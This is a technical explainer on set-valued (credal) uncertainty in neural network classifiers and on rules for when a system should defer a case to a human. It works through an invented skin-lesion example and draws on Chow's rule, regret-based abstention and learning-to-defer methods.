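# Set-valued uncertainty in neural networks as a trigger for asking humans

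## What a set of probabilities adds to a single one

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the labels might be benign, monitor (look again in a few months) and malignant. An ordinary classifier gives each label one probability. A set-valued method gives a set, which can be several complete probability distributions, an interval for each probability, or a list of labels that remain possible. The extra information is useful to engineers because a system that acts on a classifier's output needs a rule for deciding, case by case, whether the model goes ahead or a person comes in. This rule is called the ask trigger, and one reason it can call for a person is that the set is too wide.

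### One distribution, two states of knowledge

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each label, on no particular scale. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution. They depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of (3.00, 2.92, 0.47) and (9.00, 8.92, 6.47) both give about (0.50, 0.46, 0.04). If the overall level of the scores carried any information about how familiar the photograph was, softmax has removed it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes softmax probabilities as relative confidence, and gives two images for which a standard network assigned 86.9% and 94.95% to wrong labels. Both came from a collection filtered for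 images that fool such networks, so they illustrate the fault but don't measure how common it is.

Even a sensible prediction of 50% is ambiguous. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer to both questions. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it lies in the outcome itself and remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a dictionary would remove it. For a classifier, more data or a better model could remove epistemic uncertainty.

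A small calculation from the same paper shows how averaging loses the difference. Let α be the chance that a coin lands heads. If the coin is known to be fair, α is 1/2 and so is the forecast. If nothing is known about the coin, a Bayesian might treat every α from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The forecast is then the average α, which is also 1/2. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, make the same criticism of Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. That distribution may reflect a great deal of ignorance, but the prediction is an average over it and doesn't show that ignorance.

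The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. A single probability for each label can represent only the balance.

### Five networks and three lesions

The simplest way to get several distributions is to train several networks for the same task. Developers call this group an ensemble and treat disagreement among its networks as uncertainty. The example below uses an ensemble of five for the lesion classifier, with invented numbers and the labels in the order benign, monitor, malignant.

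| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Network 2 | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.85, 0.11, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Network 3 | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.55, 0.41, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Network 4 | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.15, 0.81, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Network 5 | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.05, 0.91, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
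| Average | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.50, 0.46, 0.04) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Range for benign | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Range for monitor | 0.46 | 0.06 to 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Range for malignant | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Cases 1 and 2 have the same average, so anything computed from the average alone is the same for both. This includes entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, which is 1.20 bits in each case. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, state more generally that the entropy of the averaged prediction is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs and so cannot distinguish them. The five separate outputs can distinguish them. The natural reading of Case 1 is that lesions with this appearance really do split almost evenly between benign and monitor. In Case 2, the networks have learned conflicting rules,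 and the training data did not settle which rule is right.

Formally, the ranges come from a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted mixture of them. For Case 2, the credal set consists of the five outputs and all their mixtures. Since the five outputs agree on 0.04 for malignant and differ only in how they divide the other 0.96, the set is a line segment from network 1's output to network 5's. For Case 1, the set contains only one distribution.

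The lower probability of an answer is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Both can be found by checking only the original members of the set, not the infinitely many mixtures of them, because, as Caprio and colleagues note, mixing never pushes a probability beyond the original members' extremes. The upper probability of an event is also 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. In Case 2, for example, the upper probability of benign is 0.90, so the lower probability of "monitor or malignant" is 0.10.

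A set can be wide about something that does not matter to the decision. In Case 2, the range for malignant has no width, so a clinic that worries only about missed cancers would have no more reason to ask a doctor than in Case 1.

The value of the set depends on there being somebody to ask or something more to find out. If the system must name a label now, the average is enough, and Cases 1 and 2 call for the same label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way, and answer that a real system can often refuse, wait or collect more information, which seems right.

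A Bayesian can also keep the five outputs and give each a weight. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification: Bayesian versus Credal Inference* (2021) contrasts this reading of an ensemble with the credal one, which has no weights. If networks 2, 3 and 4 all gave the same answer as network 1, and only network 5 differed, the credal range for benign would still run from 0.05 to 0.90.

In Case 3 the lesion is malignant. All five networks assign 0.95 to benign, so the set is a single point and a trigger based on its width does not ask a human. One such patient does not prove the probabilities wrong, since 2% of lesions like this one may well be malignant. It would be worse if the true share were far higher and all five networks had underestimated it, which can easily happen when they are trained on the same photographs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that estimates of uncertainty rest on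 assumptions, including that new cases resemble the training data. When they don't, both the prediction and the estimate of its uncertainty can be wrong.

### Where credal sets come from

The idea is older than machine learning. Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. Levi, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* and later books, developed a theory that represents a person's beliefs as a convex set of probability functions. He held that the evidence is sometimes too thin for an exact number, and that anyone who gives one anyway is being arbitrary. He argued for convexity on the grounds that someone torn between two distributions should keep every mixture of them open as a compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds this part of the argument less clear, and notes the puzzle that events can be independent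 under both distributions but dependent under a mixture of them. According to *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), credal sets are usually, though not always, closed and convex.

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution supports both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set can accommodate both. It gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and people prefer the bets whose odds they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a rival explanation, that people suspect the bet is rigged, and some later experiments found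 the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave imprecise probability a full mathematical theory and popularised the term. *A Credal Approach to Naive Classification* (Zaffalon, 1999) applied the idea to classification by extending naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features of a case as independent of one another once the label is fixed. *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) gave an exact procedure for learning the new model from data with missing values.

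Naive Bayes starts from a single prior, an assumption about the probabilities before any data arrive, and with few data the prior can decide the answer. The naive credal classifier starts from a set of priors and applies Bayes' rule to each, which yields a set of updated distributions. It discards a label if one other label is more probable than it under all of them, and returns the rest. In Case 2, this test keeps both benign and monitor, because three networks give one the higher probability and two give it to the other. In Case 1, it keeps only benign, which has the higher probability in all five networks, though only by 0.50 to 0.46.

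Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, checked whether the undecided cases were the hard ones. They ran ordinary naive Bayes on the same test cases and compared its results where a later version of the credal classifier had returned one label with its results where it had returned several. Naive Bayes was much less accurate on the cases with several labels in every data set they tried, and its stated probabilities were less reliable on those cases too. This is early, direct evidence that a set of probabilities can identify cases where a single-answer model fails. However, it comes from a much simpler kind of model than a deep network, and the credal classifier was sometimes too cautious, especially where values were missing.

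The same approach takes a lot of computation with deep networks. The method of Caprio and colleagues begins with several priors and several network designs and fits an approximate Bayesian network for every combination, so three priors and three designs require nine fits. Several methods that need less computation have appeared since. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) lists credal predictors built from ensembles, Bayesian networks, interval-valued inputs or adjustments to an existing model.

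### Sets of distributions and sets of answers

A prediction set is a list of candidate labels, such as {benign, monitor}, whereas a credal set contains probability distributions over labels. Builders usually want a prediction set to include the true label at a stated rate, such as 95%, and the share of sets that do include it is called the coverage. The best-known technique, conformal prediction, uses a separate batch of labelled cases to decide how large the sets must be.

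A set of labels and a set of probability distributions convey different information. One crude rule for the lesions adds labels in order of average probability until the total reaches 0.95. It gives {benign, monitor} for both Case 1 and Case 2, because it uses only the average, which doesn't show how the two cases differ. For Case 3 it gives {benign}, which leaves out the truth. Caprio and colleagues point out that conformal sets in general grow with either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, so their size doesn't show which of the two is present. A list of labels can also be derived from a set of distributions, as in the naive credal classifier, which gave Cases 1 and 2 different lists, so interpreting a two-label list requires knowing how it was built.

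### Words for handing over

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, defines an abstaining classifier as one with an extra output, such as "I do not know", in addition to the proper answers. A tumour classifier of this kind can output that instead of "benign" or "malignant". She separates abstention on outliers from abstention on ambiguous inputs, and these two situations may call for different help.

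A model abstains when it gives no answer. It defers when it hands the decision to a person, and it escalates when it pauses a task and passes it to someone with more authority or knowledge. A lesion classifier that returns "I do not know" when no one is there to receive the case has abstained, but it has not deferred or escalated.

Two numbers describe how such a system divides the work. The answer rate is the share of cases that the model handles itself. The selective risk is the error rate, or the average loss, on those cases. If the classifier receives 1,000 photographs, answers 800 and gets 40 of them wrong, its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Either number alone is easy to improve. For example, a model that answers one very easy case and refuses the rest has a selective risk near zero. Papers on selective prediction call the answer rate "coverage", but that word also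 has another sense, and Gillis and Trappenberg use both in one survey.

### The line between the two kinds moves

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces this ambiguity to the word "reducible", whose meaning depends on what one counts as knowledge.

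Uncertainty depends on the model class as well as the data, as a drawing exercise from Hüllermeier and Waegeman shows. The exercise considers every rectangle that contains all the positive points on a page and none of the negative ones. If the rectangles' sides must be parallel to the page's edges, the rectangles all agree about two of three new points and disagree about the third. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, they disagree about all three. The uncertainty grows because the modeller has permitted more explanations of the same data. The exercise is also a warning about Case 3, since some of the agreement in an ensemble may come from how few explanations its designers allowed.

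The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on which features the model receives. Two classes that overlap on one measurement, so that even the best possible model can only give probabilities, may separate completely when a second measurement is added. Suppose the clinic adds to each photograph a note of whether the lesion has changed over the past year. The even split in Case 1, which is aleatoric for a network that works from the photograph alone, might then resolve into two clear groups. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as aleatoric uncertainty falls.

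A dermatologist is in something like the position of the larger model. She can feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and order a biopsy. In five minutes, she may be able to remove uncertainty that no further training on photographs would remove. A narrow credal set around even odds, as in Case 1, therefore does not prove that asking her would be a waste of time.

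## When a question to a human is worth its cost

An ask trigger should keep down the combined harm from the model's errors, the human's errors, and the burden of asking. Accuracy on the cases the model keeps reflects only part of that total. The goal has to be chosen before the method because the same network needs different triggers for different goals. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) likewise asks researchers in its field to state which decision an uncertainty estimate should support.

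### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the classic rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give it in a form that works for any loss. Let loss(y, k) be the harm from answering k when the truth is y, and let ε be a fixed cost of abstaining. If the system answers k for an input x, its expected loss is

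Σ_y p(y | x) × loss(y, k)

The best answer is the label for which this sum is smallest. Call that smallest value r(x). Abstaining costs ε whatever the truth is. Since the decision on one photograph has no effect on the cost of any other, the system gets the lowest average cost by taking the cheaper option every time:

answer if r(x) ≤ ε; abstain if r(x) > ε

When every error has the same loss L, r(x) is L × (1 − the highest probability). If L is 100 and ε is 5, the classifier abstains whenever its highest probability is below 0.95. In the lesion example, r(x) is 50 in Cases 1 and 2, so the classifier abstains in both. Case 3 is exactly at the threshold, where either choice has an expected loss of 5.

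The rule doesn't need very precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Some organisations can't put a number on ε, for instance because errors harm health while abstentions cost money. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and maximise the answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and minimise the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved that the best strategy in both versions is still a threshold on r(x), with some random choice for cases exactly on it. This threshold is not the same as the target risk. If half the cases have a 1% chance of error and the other half 9%, a system with a target of 5% can answer all of them, because their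 average risk is 5%.

The weak point of Chow's derivation is that it takes p(y | x) to be the true probability, which is why Franc and Paplham (2025) call the resulting rule aleatoric in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*. Developers usually put a neural network's estimates into the formula as if they were true probabilities. Suppose a network estimates a 4% chance of error for some kind of lesion and the real figure is 30%. The rule compares an expected loss of 4 with a loss of 5 for asking, so it answers, although the real expected loss is 30. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for the different classes. Estimates normally contain some error, since exact probabilities are impossible to have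 in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes.

### A rule based on regret

A Bayesian can partly fix this by averaging over all the distributions that are plausible given the training data and applying Chow's rule to the average. The average includes both kinds of uncertainty but doesn't separate them, so the rule still treats Cases 1 and 2 alike. Franc and Paplham redefined the loss to get a rule that abstains only where the training data were insufficient.

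Their yardstick is the Bayes-optimal predictor, an imaginary one that has the true probabilities and gives the best answer they allow. Regret is the part of the model's expected loss that this predictor would avoid. Write θ for the unknown parameters of the process that generates the data, D for the training data, H(x, D) for the trained model's answer and h(x, θ) for the ideal one. The regret-based loss on a case is

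loss(y, H(x, D)) − loss(y, h(x, θ)) if the model answers

δ if it abstains

The difference can be negative on a single case, when the ideal predictor does worse by chance, but its average over outcomes is never negative. Because θ is unknown, the learner also averages over the values of θ that remain plausible after training, which gives the expected regret E(x, D). The best rule provably gives the ordinary Bayesian answer when E(x, D) ≤ δ and abstains otherwise.

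The proof starts from the fact that the ideal predictor's loss doesn't depend on the model's answer, so subtracting it leaves the best answer unchanged. With that answer fixed, the average penalty on an input is E(x, D) if the model answers and δ if it abstains, and the rule picks the option with the smaller penalty.

Total uncertainty, the quantity in the Bayesian version of Chow's rule, is the sum of an aleatoric part and the expected regret. What the two quantities look like depends on the loss:

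| Loss | Total uncertainty | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of a numerical prediction | Variance of the outcome under the averaged prediction | Variance of the predicted mean across plausible parameters |
| 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one | 1 − highest averaged probability | Average of the highest probabilities − highest averaged probability |
| Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Mutual information between the label and the parameters |

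Mutual information is the average amount by which learning the true parameters would reduce the entropy of the prediction. Developers of Bayesian networks already used mutual information and the variance as scores for epistemic uncertainty. The theorem gives a reason to use each score when the loss matches it.

The five networks from the lesion example can represent the plausible parameters, with equal weights. In Case 2, the networks' individual highest probabilities average 0.804, but when their predictions are averaged first, the highest probability is 0.50. The expected regret is the difference, 0.304, or 30.4 at a loss of 100 per error. The mutual information is 0.43 bits, out of a total entropy of 1.20 bits. In Cases 1 and 3, both measures are zero because the networks agree completely. With δ at 5, the rule abstains only in Case 2.

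### Two rules on one line

In Franc and Paplham's running example, a model predicts a number y from a number x. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so most are between −2 and 2. The true mean of y is 0.5x + 1, and the noise around it has variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which increases with x across this range. The model is given the noise formula but must learn the slope and intercept from ten training examples. The loss is squared error.

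If the true line is known, the expected loss at x is the noise variance. When abstaining incurs a loss of 1, Chow's rule is to answer only where the variance is at most 1, which is for x between about −12.7 and −3.3. Fewer than one input in a thousand falls in that range. A system following the rule would therefore abstain on almost every input because the noise is too strong, and would answer only where there are almost no data, since none are needed when the true line is known.

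The regret rule does nearly the opposite. Its expected regret is the variance of the fitted line at x, which is smallest near the middle of the training inputs and grows with the square of the distance from that middle. The exact values depend on the ten examples and the prior. For a rough calculation, assume that the ten inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the noise is fixed at its central value of 2.66, and there is no prior. The expected regret is then about 0.27 × (1 + x²), which passes 1 at about 1.7 on either side of zero.

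| | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 2.66 | 0.46 |
| Expected regret (rough) | 0.27 | 6.9 |
| Total uncertainty (rough) | 2.93 | 7.4 |
| Chow's rule with the true line, cost 1 | abstain | answer |
| Regret rule, cost 1 | answer | abstain |

If a system fits a line and applies Chow's rule as if that line were the true one, it also answers at x = −5. It calculates an expected loss of 0.46 there, but the figure should be about 7.4.

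Franc and Paplham simulated cubic curves 3,000 times for each of several training set sizes. They ranked the inputs by each rule's uncertainty and measured the average regret on the answered cases at every answer rate. The regret rule did best at every training set size. With few examples, the total-uncertainty rule was almost as good because most of its total was epistemic. With more examples, it behaved more like a purely aleatoric rule. The simulation is close to a check of the theorem, because the score was the quantity the regret rule minimises and the curves came from a known prior with known noise. Franc and Paplham call it a proof of concept and leave real tasks, which need heavy approximation, to later work.

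In real networks, a shortage of data is only one source of regret. Paplhám and colleagues note that measured regret also includes error from a model that is too simple for the task or badly fitted to it. They prove that a system that must limit both risk and regret should threshold a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

At x = 0 the regret rule answers despite an expected squared error of almost 3, because nobody could do much better with x alone. This justifies answering if the alternative is another prediction from x, but it is a poor reason not to ask a person who can obtain information beyond x.

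### The human's errors count too

Both rules charge a fixed amount for abstaining, ε or δ, and neither takes account of how good the person is who receives the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the constant with the expert's own expected loss, to which they allow a query cost that may vary from case to case. If every error costs L, answering costs L × the model's error probability. Asking costs L × the human's error probability, plus the price of the question. So the system should ask when

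L × (model's error probability − human's error probability) > cost of asking

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the same condition for cascades, in which a cheap model can pass a case to a more expensive one, and connected it to work on human experts. Here it is for the three lesions, with a loss of 100 per error, a cost of 5 per question and invented error rates for the doctor:

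| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 (its estimate) |
| Doctor's error probability | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gain from asking | 5 | 40 | −5 |
| Gain minus cost | 0 | 35 | −10 |
| Ask? | no | yes | no |

In Case 1, the model is as uncertain as it can be between two labels, but asking the doctor isn't worth the cost because the doctor finds the lesion nearly as hard to label as the model does. In Case 2, the model's average uncertainty is the same, but the question is worth eight times its cost.

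In Case 3 the system does not ask, and the lesion is malignant. Suppose the model is actually wrong on 40% of such lesions, not the estimated 5%. Asking would then have gained 30 at a cost of 5, so not asking was a mistake. The mistake came from the estimate used in the condition, and the condition can't detect that its estimate is wrong.

When a credal set is wide, asking can be worthwhile under some of the plausible distributions but not others, so the system needs a further rule to decide whether to ask. Across the five networks in Case 2, for example, the chance that "benign" is wrong ranges from 0.10 to 0.95, so the gain from asking ranges from 0 to 85.

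If the human is equally reliable on every case, the condition reduces to a threshold on the model's error probability, and Chow's rule is enough. For a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of case, the threshold is 0.10 + 5/100 = 0.15. Jitkrittum and colleagues list three situations in which the model's confidence alone can mislead: the second decider is good at only some kinds of case, the labels are so noisy that both deciders can only guess, or the new data differ from the training data. Human experts often specialise, so the first should be common. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built on large language models, warns that the best rule does not always defer where the model's uncertainty is highest.

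The human's error probability is hard to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag train their deferral rule on samples of the expert's past decisions, which many organisations have never collected. The burden of asking is not really constant, since one person may have to serve many systems, as *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) stresses.

A person who sees only the photograph cannot do better than the Bayes-optimal predictor for photographs, so asking that person can gain at most the model's regret. In Case 2 the expected regret was 30.4 but the doctor gained 40, so she must be using something besides the image if the five networks represent the possibilities fairly. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this when they say the expert may have side-information. Side-information matters most in Case 1, where the regret is zero. A doctor who could do a biopsy and bring her error down to 0.10 would gain 40 there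 too, but she would never be asked if the trigger were based on regret.

### When some errors are worse than others

A clinic doesn't regard a missed cancer and an unnecessary check-up as equal mistakes. With unequal costs, the condition compares expected losses instead of error probabilities:

model's expected loss − human's expected loss > cost of asking

Suppose that missing a malignant lesion incurs a loss of 1,000 and any other error a loss of 100. In Case 3, where the averaged prediction is (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), the answer "benign" has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 23, and the other two labels have higher expected losses. The doctor is still wrong on 10% of such lesions, twice the model's estimate of its own error rate, but suppose that nearly all her errors are false alarms and that she misses a cancer in only 0.1% of cases. Her expected loss is then 0.099 × 100 + 0.001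 × 1,000 = 10.9. With these losses, asking her is worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss by 12.1, which is more than the cost of 5.

With two labels and unequal error costs, Chow's rule has two separate thresholds. Let M be the cost of a missed cancer, F the cost of a false alarm, ε the cost of abstaining and p the probability that the lesion is malignant. Answering "benign" costs pM on average and answering "malignant" costs (1 − p)F, so the rule abstains when p is between ε/M and 1 − ε/F. Suppose ε is 15, with 5 for the question and 10 for the errors of the person who takes over. If both kinds of error cost 100, the system abstains when p is between 0.15 and 0.85. If a missed cancer costs 1,000, it abstains between 0.015 and 0.85, so it asks a doctor about Case 3, where the chance of malignancy is 2%. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information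 Classifiers?* (2011) gives MF/(M + F) as the value of ε above which the system should never abstain. In the second example, that value is about 91.

All this requires somebody to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. For a clinic that can't decide this, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes a separate limit on the abstention rate for each of the two classes.

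### What the person supplies

In the cases so far, the person takes over the decision and gives a label. In practice a person can supply at least four things, and an uncertainty estimate over labels represents some of them much better than others.

Uncertainty is best suited as a trigger for asking a human when the human has better judgement, as when a doctor reads the same photograph more accurately than the model. An uncertainty estimate covers only the model's side of that comparison. High regret means that a better reading of the image is possible, but data about the doctor are needed to determine whether she can provide it.

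Missing information is different because the model can ask for it and still make the decision. The value of asking is the expected loss now minus the expected loss after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the value of information, to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Suppose that half of the lesions that look like Case 1 have changed in the past year. The probabilities are (0.10, 0.84, 0.06) for those that have changed and (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for the others, which average to the original (0.50, 0.46, 0.04). Once the patient says whether the lesion has changed, the model's error probability falls from 0.50 to 0.16 if it has or 0.10 if it hasn't, an average of 0.13. At a loss of 100 per error, the question is worth 37, and the patient needs no medical training to answer it.

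In Case 1, an estimate over labels gives even odds, which can show that something is missing but not what it is or who has it. Schuster cites the suggestion that an abstaining classifier can point out which cases need further or more precise information. That seems right, but somebody still has to work out what to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the calculation to language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can put questions to their users. They weigh the expected gain from each question against the user's effort. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort.

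The third thing is a preference. Two patients with the same lesion and the same probabilities may reasonably choose differently between an early biopsy and a few months of watching. Their preferences belong in the loss function, since probabilities over diagnoses don't include them. A model can represent uncertainty about a preference if its possible answers include the different things the user might want, as when an agent is unsure which of two flights to book. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* separates gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that questions about facts the user may not know use up the user's patience without reducing the uncertainty.

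An uncertainty estimate doesn't cover whether the agent has permission to act. An agent may be 99.9% sure that deleting some files is the correct next step and still lack permission to do it. Lowering the threshold for asking wouldn't help, because the need for permission depends on the action and on who owns the files. Permission therefore needs a separate rule that applies however narrow the uncertainty set is.

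In some settings, these last kinds of question make up a large share of those asked. jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* reproduces figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 on why Claude stops during coding work. Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying vague requests (13%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%), and getting approval before acting (11%). The figures don't show how many of the stops were worth making. But close to half concerned what the user wanted and almost a quarter concerned access or permission, so a trigger that measures only doubt about the right label would have had little to measure.

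## Building a set of distributions: ensembles, credal networks and interval networks

A trigger that depends on doubt about the right label needs a set of distributions for each case, and an ordinary network produces only one. To get more, an engineer has to vary something, which could be the random numbers used to start training, the training data, the conditions expected after deployment, or the standard a model must meet to count as plausible. That choice largely determines what a wide set means and how much computation it takes to produce the set. The computation depends mainly on how many networks must be trained and how many forward passes (runs of an input through one network) each case requires.

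### Sets from several networks

Most of these methods build on the deep ensemble. An engineer trains several copies of a network, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights, then runs every new photograph through all of them. An ordinary ensemble averages the outputs, while a credal method builds a set of probability distributions that contains them all.

The convex hull, which the lesion example used, contains the outputs and all their mixtures. The alternative is the credal wrapper, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*. (Kaizheng Wang is the first author of five of the papers in this section, so much of the evidence comes from one group.) The wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the M networks gives each label k:

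lower(k) = smallest of p_1(k), …, p_M(k)

upper(k) = largest of p_1(k), …, p_M(k)

Its set, called a box, contains every distribution that stays within all of these ranges. The box always contains the hull and can be larger. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three predictors disagree about the weather. The first gives sun 0.6, cloud 0.2 and rain 0.2, the second gives sun 0.2, cloud 0.7 and rain 0.1, and the third gives sun 0.1, cloud 0.2 and rain 0.7. A forecast with sun at 0.6, cloud at 0.3 and rain at 0.1 is in the box, but no mixture of the three predictions produces it, because the only mixture with sun at 0.6 is the first prediction alone, which has rain at 0.2. In Case 2 the box and the hull are the same, since all five networks agree on the probability of malignant.

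Adding a network can widen the ranges but never narrow them, so a width limit that suits five networks may send too many cases to the doctor once the clinic moves to twenty. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) describes a hull-based method, credal ensembling, that can discard outlying outputs to stop the set from growing too large. The box was also faster in the paper's measurements, where calculating the uncertainty of the same test images took 124 seconds with the wrapper and 308 seconds with the hull.

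That calculation itself takes computing time. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty for a credal set is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. In Case 2 the highest is 1.20 bits, where benign and monitor each have probability 0.48, and the lowest is 0.53 bits, at network 5's output, so the difference is 0.68 bits. With more labels, a computer has to search for the two extremes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, using unoptimised code on one processor, the search took about 7 milliseconds per image for 10 labels and 109 milliseconds for 100. Computing the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble took 0.007 milliseconds. Merging all but the 19 most probable labels into one reduced the 109 milliseconds to 11, but made detection of unfamiliar images slightly worse. A trigger that uses only the width of each range doesn't need the search.

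### One answer from a box

Even a system that keeps a whole set usually has to name one label when it acts. The credal wrapper gets that label from the intersection probability, which starts at the lower bound of every range and moves up by the same fraction of each range's width:

p*(k) = lower(k) + α × [upper(k) − lower(k)]

α = [1 − sum of the lower bounds] / [sum of the widths]

The value of α makes the result add up to 1. In Case 2 the lower bounds are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04, which leaves 0.85 to distribute. The widths are 0.85, 0.85 and 0, a total of 1.70, so α is 0.5. The intersection probability is then

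(0.05 + 0.425, 0.06 + 0.425, 0.04) = (0.475, 0.485, 0.04)

The average of the five networks was (0.50, 0.46, 0.04), which favours "benign", whereas the wrapper's answer is "monitor". The average depends on all five outputs, three of which favour benign, while the intersection probability depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities for each label. The ranges for benign and monitor are equally wide, so monitor wins on its higher lower bound (0.06 against 0.05). A lead of 0.01 is hardly a reason to prefer "monitor". The disagreement between the two methods is better treated as a sign that the ensemble's outputs do not settle the question, and a clinic with a doctor available should not act on either answer.

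The argument for the intersection probability is that nothing justifies trusting one label's range more than another's. Simpler methods can give a label a probability outside its range. For example, dividing the upper bounds in Case 2 by their total of 1.85 gives malignant a probability of about 0.02, although every network put it at 0.04. The midpoints of the ranges add up to 1 in Case 2, but in general they don't. When all the widths are zero, as in Cases 1 and 3, the formula for α divides by zero, so the software should return the one distribution in the set.

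In tests, using the intersection probability instead of the average made little difference to accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With one network design, the average was right on 93.57% of the test images and the intersection probability on 93.47%. They also measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The intersection probability was less overconfident on deliberately corrupted images, where its error was 0.200 compared with 0.314 for the average, but somewhat less well calibrated on clean images, where its error was 0.033 compared with 0.015.

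### Why five networks can share a mistake

In Case 3, all five networks gave a malignant lesion a 0.95 probability of being benign. Suppose nearly all the malignant lesions in the training photographs were dark and this one is pale. The rule "pale means benign" lowers every network's training loss whatever its starting weights, so all five learn it. Random starting weights produce disagreement only where several rules fit the training data about equally well. A shared architecture reduces the disagreement further because it makes the same rules easy for every network to learn.

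Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, observe that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster around the best-fitting model. They cite Abe and colleagues, who found that training an ensemble without explicitly encouraging diversity minimises it. On CIFAR-10, where every member was accurate, credal ensembling gave small sets at every setting Löhr, Hofman and colleagues tried. Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement mainly reflects how sensitive training is to its random start, which is only a small part of what the model might have wrong.

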